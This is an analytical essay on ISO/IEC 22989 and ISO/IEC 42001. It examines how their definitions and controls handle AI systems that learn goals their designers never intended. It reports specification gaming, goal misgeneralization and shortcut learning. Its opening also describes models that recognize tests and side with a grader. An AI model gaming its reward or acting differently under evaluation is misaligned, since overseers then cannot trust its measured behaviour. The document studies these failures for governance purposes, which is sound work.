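A model may also recognize that it is being tested. When Højmark and colleagues showed models the conflict between grader and user openly, some sided with the user because they reasoned that a grader would reward them for it. An observer would have mistaken this for loyalty to the user. The researchers put the information about the conflict into training documents partly to avoid this problem. They also checked their method on models deliberately trained to please the grader, the users or OpenAI's leadership, and it identified the right one each time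 on short programming tasks. They limit their conclusions to the kinds of task tested, because a model that follows the grader when it writes code may respond to something else in ordinary conversation.

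## Whose goals do the ISO/IEC 22989 definitions describe?

The definitions printed in clause 3 of ISO/IEC 42001 attribute objectives only to people. But the clause also imports the definitions in ISO/IEC 22989, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology*, published in July 2022, seventeen months before ISO/IEC 42001. Some of these imported definitions attribute goals to machines.

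Seven of the vocabulary's 35 entries under "terms related to AI" mention a goal or an objective, but neither word has its own entry there.

| Entry | Wording | Who sets the goal |
|---|---|---|
| AI system (3.1.4) | "human-defined objectives" | People |
| AI agent (3.1.1) | "its goals" | Left open |
| Autonomy (3.1.5) | A goal that the system can modify | The system, once it has made a change |
| Planning (3.1.26) | "a specified goal" | Somebody or something unnamed |
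| Task (3.1.35) | "a specific goal" | Left open |
| Procedural knowledge (3.1.28) | Steps "to reach a goal" | Left open |
| Knowledge (3.1.21) | "goal-oriented systematic use" | Left open |

### Objectives that people define

ISO/IEC 22989 defines an AI system (entry 3.1.4) as an engineered system that generates outputs such as forecasts or decisions "for a given set of human-defined objectives". This is the most important of the imported definitions because ISO/IEC 42001 uses the term "AI system" throughout.

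The word "for" in the definition must refer to what people built the system to do, even if it does something else. On a stricter reading, the outputs would have to serve the objectives, and the boat-racing agent in CoastRunners would not be an AI system, because people wanted it to finish the race and it circled a lagoon instead. An organization could then argue that its worst failures fell outside its AI management system, which SC 42 is very unlikely to have intended. A system that has learned the wrong goal is therefore still an AI system, but the definition doesn't help describe what went wrong with it.

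"Human-defined objectives" is also ambiguous between two of the meanings that engineers need to keep apart. The hospital that wants accurate summaries has defined a system objective, and its engineers have defined a training objective by choosing a formula. Both are human-defined. The fit is looser when the formula contains a reward model, because nobody wrote that model's scoring rule down. The definition can probably stretch to this case, since people chose the method and supplied the comparisons. (The OECD and the European Union now use definitions that also allow for implicit objectives.)

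### An agent and "its goals"

Entry 3.1.1 defines an AI agent as an automated entity that senses its environment, responds to it and "takes actions to achieve its goals". The agent in CoinRun fits this description, but its goals could be the coin its designers wanted it to collect, the reward that training maximized, or the right-hand end of the level, where it went. The definition is compatible with all three, and the entry has no notes to narrow the choice.

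The word "its" doesn't settle whose goals the definitions describe either, because a goal can belong to something that didn't set it. A saleswoman's targets are hers even if her manager set them. A thermostat that keeps a room at 20 degrees arguably pursues its own goal in the same weak sense, even though the occupant set the temperature.

ISO/IEC 22989 doesn't establish that an AI agent's goals are the human-defined objectives in entry 3.1.4, the definition of "AI system". Most readers probably assume they are, because treating an AI agent as a kind of AI system is the most natural way to make the two entries agree. But while the entries for expert systems, general AI and narrow AI all refer back to "AI system", the entry for "AI agent" describes an "automated entity" and cross-references only the definition of "automated". ISO definitions are meant to be able to replace the defined term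 in a sentence. Replacing "automated" with its definition gives an entity that works without human intervention under specified conditions and acts to achieve its goals. That wording doesn't require a person to have defined the goals.

The gap has an advantage, because it makes this the only definition that easily covers a learned goal. An engineer could correctly write that the agent "takes actions to achieve its goals" and mean reaching the right-hand wall. But the designers could write the same sentence and mean reaching the coin, so the definition doesn't distinguish between the two goals.

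The import also means that an agent's goals count as its objectives under ISO/IEC 42001, because Note 3 to the standard's definition of "objective" makes "goal" a near-synonym. Note 4 reserves only the compound "AI objective" for the organization, so a writer can still refer to "the agent's objectives". The two standards don't contradict each other here, but readers have to notice for themselves that an AI objective is different from an AI agent's objective.

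The introduction to the vocabulary lists words such as "intelligent", "understanding", "learning" and "decisions", and cautions that SC 42 does not intend to anthropomorphize AI systems, some of which "can rudimentarily simulate such characteristics". "Goal" isn't on the list, but the list ends with "etc.", so the caution presumably applies to it too. This is a sensible warning against reading a mind into software, but a system can have learned goals without a mind if a goal is only what its behaviour tends towards. For example, an agent that has learned to head for the wall runs past the coin even if it only simulates wanting to reach the wall.

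### Autonomy as the power to change a goal

Under entry 3.1.5, an autonomous system has to be "capable of modifying its intended domain of use or goal" without outside intervention, control or supervision. This is much stricter than common usage, which calls a machine autonomous if it works without a driver or an operator. A driverless taxi that finds its own way across a city is only automated under this definition, because the passenger chose the destination. The heading "Automated vehicles" in the vocabulary's chapter on applications is consistent with this.

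Entry 3.1.5 goes furthest of the seven in allowing for goals that no person specified, because a system that changes its goal with no outside involvement then has such a goal. This is in tension with entry 3.1.4, in which an AI system's objectives are human-defined. The two entries are compatible if 3.1.4 refers to the objectives that people started with and 3.1.5 refers to the goal that the system may later replace them with. Entry 3.1.5 also avoids a formal contradiction by using the word "system" instead of the defined term "AI system".

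But researchers have observed a different route to an unspecified goal from the one in this definition. The CoinRun agent acquired its tendency to run right during training, not by modifying an earlier goal, and there is no reason to think it had ever pursued the coin as such. Engineers also designed and ran the training, so the process involved external control. The agent was therefore not autonomous in the vocabulary's sense, even though nobody had chosen what it was heading for. An organization that looked for unspecified goals only in its autonomous systems would miss this case, and probably most others like it.

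Continuous learning, which entry 3.1.9 defines as incremental training while a system is in operation, makes the boundary harder to draw. A news app might retrain its recommender every night to get more clicks. In January it might mostly recommend stories close to each reader's interests, and by June mostly stories that make readers angry. Whether the recommender counts as autonomous depends on whether it has modified its goal, and the standard does not define "goal". If the word means the training objective, the goal is the same as before, but if it means what the recommender's behaviour tends towards, the goal has changed without anyone deciding that it should.

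The entry is also ambiguous in a smaller way, because "intended" may apply only to "domain of use" or to "goal" as well. If it applies to both, the goal is one that people have in mind, which a system can depart from but can hardly modify. The first reading makes better sense, and it also makes the goal the system's.

ISO/IEC 22989 defines a heteronomous system, the opposite of an autonomous one, as operating under the constraint of external intervention, control or oversight (3.1.16). This doesn't clarify autonomy much, because it describes the conditions a system runs in, whereas autonomy depends on what the system could do. An unattended thermostat is neither autonomous nor heteronomous, and a closely monitored model that could change its own goal if left alone is difficult to classify.

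### Planning, tasks and the missing entry

Clause 6.2 of ISO/IEC 42001 is titled "AI objectives and planning to achieve them". A computer scientist could misread both "objectives" and "planning". Planning is also a branch of AI in which a program works out a sequence of actions, such as the moves a warehouse robot makes to fetch a box. ISO/IEC 22989 includes a warning about "planning" but not about "objective".

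ISO/IEC 22989 defines planning in entry 3.1.26 under the domain label "artificial intelligence", which limits the definition to that field so that the word can have another meaning elsewhere. Within AI, planning means computational processes that assemble a workflow from a set of actions in order to reach a specified goal. A note adds that in standards on the AI life cycle or AI management, the word can also refer to actions that human beings take. SC 42 wrote this before ISO/IEC 42001 was published, so it anticipated that engineers and managers would use the word differently. The title of clause 6.2 of ISO/IEC 42001 contains both "planning" and "objectives", but SC 42 did not address the same problem with "objectives".

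Of the 35 entries, only "goal", "artificial intelligence", "knowledge" and "task" have a domain label. Several entries have notes to prevent misreadings. A note under "prediction" explains that a prediction need not concern the future. Another explains that knowledge in AI "does not imply a cognitive capability", contrary to how some other fields use the term. A similar note would have been useful under "goal".

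We can only guess why "planning" received this treatment and "objective" didn't. Planning is a recognized field of AI with its own heading in the vocabulary (9.4), so it needed an entry anyway, and anyone drafting that entry would have thought of the planning clause in every management system standard. "Objective" has no corresponding field, and it may have looked like an ordinary English word that didn't need a definition. The vocabulary does include "performance", with the same definition and first two notes as the harmonized structure, so not all management terms were left to other standards.

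The definition of planning in entry 3.1.26 also matters for learned goals, because it requires a specified goal, though not necessarily one specified by a person. An engineer would naturally say that a network that engages in mesa-optimization, ranking possible plans by its own standard, is planning. Under the definition, it is planning only if a standard encoded in the network's parameters counts as "specified". That reading is defensible, since the parameters do determine the standard, but it stretches the word a good deal. On the ordinary reading, the definition excludes the kind of planning that worries these researchers most.

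A task is an "action required to achieve a specific goal" (3.1.35). "Specific" is slightly broader than "specified", because a goal, such as running to the right-hand wall, can be specific without anyone having stated it. However, the notes suggest work that people assign, such as classification, ranking or translation.

Much of the vocabulary depends on the definition of "task". According to a note to "AI system", the system's model can be used to conduct tasks. Narrow AI focuses on defined tasks, general AI handles a broad range of them, and a robot performs intended ones. "Task" is in turn defined by reference to a "goal", which the standard does not define. Readers will normally give "goal" its everyday meaning, which covers both what somebody asks for and what they actually want.

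### The gap between data and reality

Two definitions related to data come closer to the problem than any that mention goals. One is "ground truth", the value of the target variable for a particular item of labelled data (3.2.7). According to a note, the term does not imply that the labelled data consistently match the real world. In a hospital, the ground truth for an X-ray might be a radiologist's mistaken diagnosis. The vocabulary therefore allows for the possibility that a model trains on something other than what people want it to learn. This is one way specification gaming arises, but it is unrelated to goal misgeneralization.

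A test can follow the definition of test data and still reveal little about a system's goal. Test data are used to assess the final model, and a note requires them to be disjoint from the training and validation data (3.2.14). Suppose the designers of the hypothetical coin game keep back 50 new levels for testing, each with its coin at the right-hand end. These levels are disjoint from the 100 training levels and meet the definition. But the policy that walks to the coin and the policy that walks right both still earn 10 points in every level, so the test can't distinguish them. To do that, it would need levels where walking right doesn't reach the coin.

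### How the draft amendment describes alignment

ISO/IEC published the 2022 vocabulary a few months before the public release of ChatGPT. SC 42 has since drafted an amendment on generative AI, meaning systems that produce new content such as text, images or code. National bodies voted on this draft, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology — Amendment 1* (2025), between 25 August and 17 November 2025.

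The draft adds seventeen definitions, including "foundation model", "large language model" and "token", but doesn't change the existing entries on AI systems, agents and autonomy. It also defines "transformer" twice, once as a network that models relationships in sequential data and once as a network with an encoder and a decoder. The committee is evidently willing to give a word two definitions when engineers use it in two senses.

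The draft's new entry for "prompt" affects what it means for people to define a system's objectives. It defines a prompt as an input that gives a generative AI system overarching instructions. A chatbot can therefore receive a new objective with every conversation, after its training has ended. In many current products, one AI agent also writes the instructions for another. Software then specifies the second agent's immediate objective, and the human who defined an objective is further up the chain of instructions.

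Elsewhere the draft describes parts of a system as trying to do things. In a generative adversarial network, as ISO/IEC describes it, one network attempts to create samples that resemble the data and another tries to distinguish them from real ones. "Tries" is shorthand for a training objective. Engineers reward the first network when the second mistakes its samples for real ones, and reward the second when it tells them apart. The people who build the system want realistic pictures, and training the two networks is a means to that end. The system therefore has one system objective and two opposing training objectives, and the phrase "human-defined objectives" covers all three.

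The draft adds two sentences on alignment to the end of clause 5.18, on societal impact, but alignment is not among the seventeen definitions. The first sentence describes AI alignment as "the endeavour of ensuring that AI system use and outcomes are aligned" with people's values and expectations and with "human-centric objectives". The second describes safety alignment as a subset of AI alignment that implements safeguards within the AI system and its use.

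Researchers who worry about learned goals usually call a system aligned when it pursues what people want it to pursue. The draft instead applies the word to how people use a system and to the outcomes. If a fraudster gets a language model to write scam letters, that is a failure of alignment in the draft's sense, even though the model may have done exactly what its user wanted. Outcomes also depend on circumstances as well as on the system. The CoinRun agent collected its coins during training, so anyone judging by outcomes would have called it aligned.

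There is still a good case for this wording. People can observe outcomes, but they have no reliable way to determine a large model's goal. Outcomes are also what the people affected care about. A patient harmed by a wrong summary is no better off if the model's goal was a good one. To ensure good outcomes in new situations, developers have to know how the system will behave in them, which depends largely on what it has learned. A reader who takes "ensuring" in this sense can therefore get from the draft's wording to learned goals. But nothing in the draft discourages a weaker reading, in which acceptable past results are enough and learned goals never come up.

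"Human-centric objectives" is a new phrase alongside "human-defined objectives". It concerns whose interests an objective serves, whereas the older phrase concerns who set it. If a gambling company decides that its app should keep people playing for longer, that objective is human-defined, but few would call it human-centric. None of the seventeen definitions explains "human-centric", and the draft's two sentences on alignment don't specify whose values count when users, owners and the public disagree. Neither "human-centric" nor "human-defined" describes an objective that arose in training.

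"Within the AI system" is the only part of the passage that refers to the inside of the system. It would cover training a model to refuse requests for help with weapons. But people add safeguards of this kind, and a model can have several and still tend towards the wrong thing in cases they don't cover.

The passage's placement under societal impact, rather than in clause 5.15 on trustworthiness, also matters. Clause 5.15 covers robustness, reliability, resilience, controllability, explainability, predictability, transparency, and bias and fairness, most of which someone can try to assess in a particular system. If alignment were among them, readers would be more likely to ask how aligned a given system is and how anyone could tell. Under societal impact, it reads more like an aspiration for the technology as a whole. The placement is defensible, since values and expectations are social matters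 and a system has no societal impact until people use it. But the draft leaves clause 5.15 unchanged, so nothing there points readers from controllability or predictability to alignment, even though people would most want both properties in a misaligned system.

SC 42's draft covers unwanted behaviour when it has an established name. The catalogue summary published with the draft's German-titled listing, ISO/IEC's *Informationstechnik* (2025), describes hallucination as a tendency of generative models to produce content not directly grounded in source data. Hallucination is not a goal in the ordinary sense, but its inclusion shows that a standard can cover something a model learned that no developer specified.

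### The status of the draft

The wording of the amendment is not final. In June 2026 ISO still listed it at stage 40.60, the close of voting, which it had reached the previous November. The catalogue entry for the parallel European version gives 17 March 2027 as the publication date. The draft carries a warning that it may change, and at least one cross-reference needs correcting. A note refers readers to entry 3.3.20 for self-supervised learning, but that entry is for large language models. SC 42 could also reword, move or drop the sentences on alignment in response to national bodies' comments.

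SC 42 registered a second amendment on 26 October 2025, before voting on the first had closed. The public record of ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology — Amendment 2* (2025) does not state what the amendment covers. The amendment was still at an early stage in June 2026, so it may give SC 42 another chance to define "goal" or revise the entry on agents.

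ISO/IEC 23053, a companion to the vocabulary, sets out a framework for AI systems that use machine learning. The draft amendment refers readers to it for more on self-supervised learning and generative adversarial networks. Within this family of standards, it is the obvious place to explain loss functions and how they relate to what people want. Its own amendment on generative AI, ISO/IEC's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems Using Machine Learning (ML)* (2025), went to the vote on the same dates. But ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't list ISO/IEC 23053 as a normative reference, meaning a document that users need in order to apply the standard, so an organization can conform to ISO/IEC 42001 without reading it.

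### Would the amendment bind users of ISO/IEC 42001?

Clause 2 of ISO/IEC 42001, on normative references, cites ISO/IEC 22989:2022, but Clause 3 applies the terms and definitions "given in ISO/IEC 22989", without a year. The difference matters because, in ISO standards, only the cited edition of a dated reference applies, whereas an undated reference means the latest edition, including any amendments.

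If the undated wording in clause 3 governs, the seventeen new definitions will become part of ISO/IEC 42001's vocabulary on the day the amendment is published. If the year in clause 2 governs, SC 42 would have to change ISO/IEC 42001 itself to include them. The second reading is better because clause 2 identifies the documents a standard depends on, and clause 3 can refer back to one of them by number without repeating the year. It would also be strange for the committee to specify an edition in clause 2 and then leave it open in clause 3.

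The usual rule suggests that a reference to "ISO/IEC 22989:2022" doesn't include amendments, even though an amendment doesn't create a new edition. The rule mentions amendments only for undated references, and that mention would be unnecessary if dated references included them too.

On either reading, the sentences on alignment set no requirements. Clause 3 of ISO/IEC 42001 imports terms and definitions from ISO/IEC 22989, but the sentences on alignment are explanatory text in clause 5 of that vocabulary. Its longer treatments of agents (5.3), reinforcement learning (5.11.4) and controllability (5.15.5) are also explanatory text, as is clause 6.2.2 on inception, the first stage of a system's life cycle. Even an imported definition only fixes what a word means where a requirement uses it. An auditor could not record a nonconformity against the sentences on alignment because they contain no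 "shall".

CEN and CENELEC adopted the 2022 vocabulary, ISO/IEC 22989, as a European standard in June 2023 "without any modification". The amendment is going through the European and international procedures in parallel, so the European vocabulary should change in the same way.

The draft could still have some influence on practice. SC 42's programme in June 2026 listed no amendment to ISO/IEC 42001, but it did list an early-stage guide to implementing the standard, ISO/IEC 42003. That guide could use the draft's account of alignment. An organization could already put the same account into its own AI policy. Clause 6.2 requires AI objectives to be consistent with the policy, so an auditor could then ask how the organization's objectives reflect its commitment to alignment. But since the commitment would be to alignment as the draft describes it, the organization could answer entirely in terms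 of use and outcomes.

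## Where could a learned goal enter the requirements and controls?

ISO/IEC 42001 does not require an organization to find out what its trained systems tend towards. An organization that already knew could record this under several of the standard's requirements and controls, though usually as something else, such as a harm, a failed test or a complaint. The table lists the provisions that come closest. Clauses 4.1 and 6.1.4 bind every organization that claims conformity, the controls in Annex A bind those that select them, and Annex B gives advice.

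| Provision | What it calls for | Whose goal it concerns | Could someone record a learned goal there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1 | Considering the intended purpose of AI systems | That of the people who provide or use the system | No, but it supplies something to compare one with |
| 6.1.4 | Assessing consequences for people and societies | Nobody's directly | Its effects, and perhaps the goal as their source |
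| A.6.1.2 | Objectives for responsible development | The organization's | Only an objective about learned goals |
| A.9.3 | Objectives for responsible use | The organization's | Only an objective about learned goals |
| B.6.2.2 | The rationale for a system "and its goals" | Unclear | Only if a trained model already exists |
| B.6.2.3 | A record of design choices | Nobody's | No |
| B.4.4 | A record of tools, including "optimization methods" | Nobody's | No |
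| B.6.2.4 | Evaluation against documented criteria | The organization's | As a failed criterion |
| B.6.2.6 | Monitoring against "design goals" | The designers' | As a fall in performance |
| B.9.3 | Human oversight | The organization's | As a concern about outputs |
| B.10.3 | Corrective action by suppliers | The buyer's | As a failure to perform "as intended" |

### Intended purpose and impact assessment

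Clause 4.1 requires the organization to consider the intended purpose of the AI systems it develops, provides or uses. The standard doesn't define "intended purpose", but the phrase can hardly cover a goal that nobody intended. The clause matters here because a learned goal can only be judged wrong by comparing it with a purpose. If the hospital had never decided that its model was for writing accurate summaries, nobody could object that the summaries tended towards something else. However, clause 4.1 only requires the organization to consider the purpose, not to record it in writing. Annex B suggests including it in the technical documentation (B.6.2.7).

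Clause 6.1.4 is more demanding. It requires the organization to determine and document how a system's deployment, intended use and foreseeable misuse could affect individuals, groups and societies. Suppose the hospital's model has learned to write summaries that look thorough, and one summary reports two pages of normal test results but omits a penicillin allergy. The doctors used the system as the hospital intended, so the assessment covers the harm as a consequence of intended use. It isn't misuse, because the guidance treats misuse as something people do. B.5.5 recommends analysing "how actors can misuse AI systems".

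The hospital can record this harm without recording the goal behind it. Under B.5.2, an assessment can identify "sources, events and outcomes", so the hospital could name the model's tendency as the source, but it could also record only "incomplete summaries". B.5.3 suggests documenting "predictable failures", but whether a failure of this kind is predictable depends on what the assessor knows. Anyone who noticed that the coin in CoinRun was always at the right-hand end could have predicted that the agent might ignore a coin placed elsewhere, but someone who had only the scores could not have.

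Clause 8.4 requires impact assessments at planned intervals or when significant changes "are proposed to occur". The parallel clause on risk assessment also covers changes that occur without being proposed. The difference may be a drafting accident, but it affects systems that keep learning. When the news app's recommender shifted towards stories that make readers angry, nobody had proposed the change, so the app's owner could wait for the next planned assessment.

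### From a fairness objective to model training

Control A.6.1.2 requires the organization to document objectives for responsible development and to build measures for achieving them into the development life cycle. The guidance takes fairness as its example and traces it through five stages, ending with "etc." The bank's objective was that wrong rejections of creditworthy applicants should differ by at most two percentage points between age groups. It might pass through the stages like this:

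1. **Requirements specification:** the bank writes the two-point limit into the requirements for the model.
2. **Data acquisition:** it collects enough past loans from each age group. It knows who repaid only among people it lent to, so it may have to approve some doubtful applications to learn whom it wrongly rejects.
3. **Data conditioning:** it makes sure that a young applicant's short credit history doesn't enter the data as a bad one.
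4. **Model training:** it changes what training optimizes.
5. **Verification and validation:** it measures the gap on loans it kept out of training.

The guidance doesn't specify how to do the fourth step. One way is to add a penalty to the average loss L(θ) that the bank was already using:

$$L_{\text{fair}}(\theta)=L(\theta)+\lambda\,\big(m_1(\theta)-m_2(\theta)\big)^2$$

Among borrowers who repaid, m₁ and m₂ are the average repayment probabilities that the model gave to two age groups, and λ sets how heavily the loss penalizes a gap between them. If the averages are 0.85 and 0.75 and λ is 10, the gap adds 0.1 to the loss, and training will tend to narrow it.

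At this step an organizational objective becomes part of a training objective, and no other passage in ISO/IEC 42001 connects the two so directly. The two don't match exactly, because the bank promised similar rates of wrong rejection but the penalty evens out average predictions. What the model learns from the new formula is a separate question. Suppose that nearly all the bank's creditworthy borrowers under 30 held student accounts, and that training narrowed the gap by making the model favour people with such accounts. The bank has followed the guidance at every stage, and the gap in wrong rejections is one percentage point on the loans kept out of training.

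Then the bank stops offering student accounts. New applicants under 30 lose their advantage, and the gap rises to eight points. The model had always tended to approve holders of student accounts, and nothing in the fairness example would have led anyone to look for that.

The bank could have chosen a different objective under the same control, such as that the model shouldn't depend on features that merely correlate with creditworthiness. This would be an organizational objective about learned goals. A.6.1.2 allows such an objective, but the guidance doesn't suggest it.

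Control A.9.3 requires only that the organization identify and document its objectives for responsible use. B.9.3 gives nine examples, including fairness, reliability, robustness, safety and accessibility. All nine are qualities that people want from a system or from those who run it. Reliability and robustness are the most closely related to learned goals, since a system with the wrong goal will probably fail at both eventually. But an organization could document all nine without considering what goals its system has learned.

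### Whose goals does B.6.2.2 mean?

The guidance on requirements, B.6.2.2, recommends documenting "the rationale for developing an AI system and its goals". "Its" could refer to the AI system, the nearer noun, or to the organization, the subject of the sentence.

On the first reading, the hospital would write that the system should produce accurate summaries. On the second, the hospital might write that it wants doctors to spend less time on records. Guidance on specifying a system would then leave out what the system should do, which would be odd. The first reading also fits B.6.2.6, which recommends monitoring whether a system continues to meet "its design goals", where "its" can only mean the system's. The factors that B.6.2.2 then lists support the second reading, because they include a business case, a customer request and government policy, which are all reasons an organization might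 have.

A third possibility is that the goals in B.6.2.2 belong to the development project. *Management System Support for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2021) compared the standard's working draft at the time with European proposals on AI. Mock, Schmitz and colleagues wrote it for Fraunhofer IAIS, a German research institute that belonged to the national committee mirroring SC 42, and Microsoft sponsored the study. In their summary, the draft called for documenting the "objectives of the development and success indicators". B.6.2.2 may descend from that passage, but SC 42 may have changed the wording before 2023, so this is only a hint.

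The first reading is the most natural, but it still refers to a system objective. Before engineers build a model from scratch, it hasn't learned anything, so "its goals" can only be what people want from it. But Control A.6.2.2 also covers "material enhancements to existing systems", and a hospital that builds on a purchased language model starts with whatever tendencies the model already has. Somebody documenting "its goals" could then describe those tendencies without misusing English. That would still strain a sentence about rationale, because there is no rationale for a goal that nobody chose.

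B.6.2.2 also recommends revisiting the requirements if the finished system cannot "operate as intended". By then the hospital may well know that its model has learned to look thorough. But it could follow the guidance by changing the requirements without writing down what the model had learned. It could also ignore the sentence about goals, since the binding control mentions only requirements.

### The missing formula

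Control A.6.2.3 requires the organization to document a system's design and development. B.6.2.3 lists nine kinds of design choice, including the machine-learning approach, the learning algorithm and type of model, the hardware, and the way the system presents its outputs. The loss or reward isn't on the list. The example given for the approach, "supervised vs. unsupervised", also leaves out reinforcement learning.

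The list isn't exhaustive, and a conscientious engineer would put the reward formula under "how the model is intended to be trained". This matters because the formula can't be inferred from the rest of the record. The same learning algorithm can train a model on many different rewards. OpenAI could have rewarded its CoastRunners agent for its position in the race and kept the algorithm, the network and the game unchanged. A record that listed only those three things would have been the same whether the boat raced or circled in a lagoon.

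B.4.4 lists "optimization methods" among the tools that an organization can document. An optimization method is a procedure for improving a score, but it doesn't determine which score to improve. B.4.4 refers readers to ISO/IEC 23053 for more detail, and that standard has separate clauses on optimization methods and reinforcement learning. An engineer who follows the reference may therefore reach the subject, but outside ISO/IEC 42001.

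The full text of ISO/IEC 42001, which the Bureau of Indian Standards reproduces, also contains no vocabulary specific to training objectives. It uses related words only in other senses.

| Term | Occurrences | Sense |
|---|---|---|
| "Reward" | None | |
| "Loss function" | None | "Loss" occurs twice in 7.5.3, for loss of confidentiality and of integrity |
| "Objective function" | None | |
| "Reinforcement" | None | "Reinforce" or "reinforced" occurs three times, about social biases, security measures and customers' confidence |
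| "Alignment" | Four | Agreement among management standards, between policies (twice), and between stored assessments and their required elements |
| "Goal" or "goals" | Five | A synonym for "objective", environmental goals, "its goals" in B.6.2.2, and "design goals" (twice) |

"Incentives" occurs once, in a note to clause 4.1, as part of the organization's external context, and refers to pressures on people and firms. B.10.3 uses "aligned" in a sense a little closer to AI alignment, when it deals with suppliers' systems whose impacts "are not aligned with the responsible approach" of the organization. There, as in the draft amendment to the vocabulary, alignment concerns a system's effects on people and not the goals the system pursues.

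The generality of management standards does not fully explain these absences. The University of Edinburgh's lecture slides on the standard, *Implementation of 42001*, describe the life-cycle controls as placing requirements on the process while they "leave many details undefined". That is a fair description of the controls, but Annex B is quite technical in places. It covers imputing missing data, scaling variables, model inversion attacks and F1 scores. A reader who can use advice on imputation could also use advice to write down the loss function. The ISO/IEC rule against product specifications does not prevent a standard from recommending that the formula be recorded.

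### Evaluation, monitoring and human oversight

Control A.6.2.4 requires the organization to define measures for verification and validation, the checks that a system meets its specification and suits its intended use. The guidance recommends documenting criteria, such as acceptable error rates, and evaluating the system against them. It also mentions considering how well test data represent "the intended domain of use". Testing on such data could reveal a wrong goal if the organization describes the domain broadly enough. In the coin game, the description would have to include levels with coins in many places, where an agent that only runs to the right would fail.

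B.6.2.4 also lets the organization document acceptable reasons for missing a minimum level of performance. Its examples are poor image resolution and background noise, which are sensible for a camera or a microphone. But failures caused by a learned goal also tend to appear under particular conditions. A developer who saw the agent fail only on levels with "unusual coin placement" might list that as an acceptable factor, and so dismiss the best evidence of what the agent had learned.

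For systems in operation, B.6.2.6 offers a worked example. An organization can decide that the F1 score is a suitable metric, after considering the impact of false positives and false negatives, and then set a value for the system to reach. The formula is:

$$F_1=\frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN}$$

TP is the number of cases the system correctly flags, FP the number of false alarms and FN the number of cases it misses. The score runs from 0 to 1. Suppose a hospital sets a minimum score of 0.85 for a system that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays. It tests the system on 1,000 images, 100 of which show pneumonia. The system finds 90 of them, misses 10 and raises 20 false alarms, so its score is 180/210, or about 0.86, and it passes. The engineers would normally have trained the model on a loss like the bank's and calculated F1 afterwards, so the minimum of 0.85 is a system objective that is not part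 of the training objective.

Two models can produce the same counts, and so the same score of 0.86, for different reasons. One might respond to signs of disease in the lungs, and the other to a mark left by the portable scanner that staff take to the sickest patients. Then the hospital starts using the portable scanner for everyone. On the next 1,000 images, again with 100 cases, the first model does as well as before. The second flags every patient, and its score falls to 200/1,100, or about 0.18.

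Monitoring under B.6.2.6 should reveal the fall in performance, provided somebody establishes the patients' true diagnoses. The guidance recommends checking that deployed systems continue to meet their "design goals", meaning what the designers wanted. For a system that has stopped learning, the guidance gives the usual cause of a change in performance as "concept or data drift", a change in the incoming data or in what they mean, and mentions retraining as a response. The X-ray data have changed, but the model was relying on a shortcut from the start. Retraining on the new images would probably remove that shortcut, but the model might learn another that happens to work on those images, and the hospital could close the matter without learning why the first model failed.

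B.6.2.6 also notes that some assessments of performance can require "controlled introduction of erroneous or spurious data", which could help the hospital find the shortcut before deployment. If testers added the scanner's mark to images of healthy lungs, only the second model would flag them. No other passage in the standard comes so close to describing a test for a learned goal. However, the test is optional, and testers would have to suspect the mark before they could add it.

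A learned goal could also enter the records through human oversight. B.9.3 recommends deciding where in the life cycle people should oversee a system, for instance by checking its outputs, with the authority to override them. Staff can also report concerns about those outputs or about changes in the system's ability to produce correct ones. A radiologist who noticed that the false alarms came from one scanner could report it, and such a report may be the most likely way for a learned goal to be described in an organization's files.

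Reviewers have weaknesses that the guidance doesn't discuss. They usually see one output at a time, but a tendency shows up only across many. They may also share a blind spot with the people whose preferences shaped the training. If the hospital's model learned to look thorough because raters liked thorough-looking answers, busy doctors may like its summaries for the same reason.

An organization that buys its model may never see the training objective. B.10.3 recommends that the organization require corrective action from a supplier whose system doesn't "perform as intended" and make sure the supplier delivers adequate documentation. That documentation can include design choices, but the guidance doesn't mention the loss or reward.

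### Is the existing wording enough?

A defender of the text could argue that SC 42 didn't need to name learned goals, because "as intended" already covers every way a system can depart from its purpose, including ways nobody has yet described. Annex B uses the phrase six times about how a system operates or performs, and Annex C refers to training and verifying systems for "the intended behaviour". A model that flags scanner marks isn't doing what the hospital intended, whatever the cause.

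Requirements can also be implied, so a hospital may have a requirement that its X-ray model respond to lungs even if it never wrote that down. The organization can also set any evaluation criteria and add its own controls. For example, a bank worried about shortcuts could add a control on them.

Another reason not to require organizations to record learned goals is that they might record confident guesses, since there is no reliable way to determine a large model's goal. Mock and colleagues also judged the 2021 draft sufficient to cover the technical dimensions of trustworthy AI, in that it led organizations to set up processes for those dimensions, and they valued the flexibility it left.

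This is a good answer to the claim that the standard forbids or prevents attention to learned goals. It is a weaker argument for leaving the text unchanged, because the provisions with practical force are narrower than the phrase "as intended". B.6.2.4 recommends evaluating a system against the documented criteria, and B.6.2.6 recommends making assessments more complete and reliable "with respect to the defined criteria". An implied expectation that never becomes a criterion may still count as a requirement, but neither passage calls for testing it. The freedom to add controls has a similar weakness, since under clause 6.1.3 an organization selects controls to treat risks it has already identified.

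In their introduction, Mock and colleagues mention the opacity of many AI methods as an obstacle to verifying "what an AI system has actually learned". They also concluded that a certified management system can be a basis for trusting an AI system but isn't sufficient, and that assuring the system itself would need more detailed technical requirements and assessments.

The provisions therefore require organizations to test outputs against criteria that people have stated, but they require nothing about behaviour those criteria don't cover. If its documented criterion were "reaches the target", an organization could approve the model that Arghal and colleagues tested on a grid, and follow every provision in the table, without anyone mentioning that the model sometimes picked up useless keys.

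## Does the risk assessment catch a system that pursues the wrong goal?

The risk assessment in ISO/IEC 42001 works best when the system has learned a wrong goal that interferes with one of the organization's objectives. If the system harms people while meeting every AI objective, the organization can complete the assessment in good faith and leave the harm out.

### Two definitions of risk

Entry 3.7 of ISO/IEC 42001 defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty". ISO 31000, ISO's general guidelines on risk management, defines it as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Overview of Trustworthiness in Artificial Intelligence* (2022), the Indian edition of the technical report ISO/IEC TR 24028, reproduces the longer definition. "Risk" is one of the twenty terms that come from the harmonized structure, so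 SC 42 did not choose the shorter definition with AI in mind. But it did take its definition of "control" from ISO 31000.

The shorter definition of risk suits learned goals rather well. Its notes define an effect as a deviation from the expected, and uncertainty as a full or partial lack of information about an event, its consequence or its likelihood. An organization that deploys a large model has this kind of uncertainty about the model's goal, since nobody can reliably determine what the goal is. The organization can therefore record a risk without first showing that the model has learned the wrong goal. Under ISO 31000's definition, it would also have to identify an objective that the uncertainty affects.

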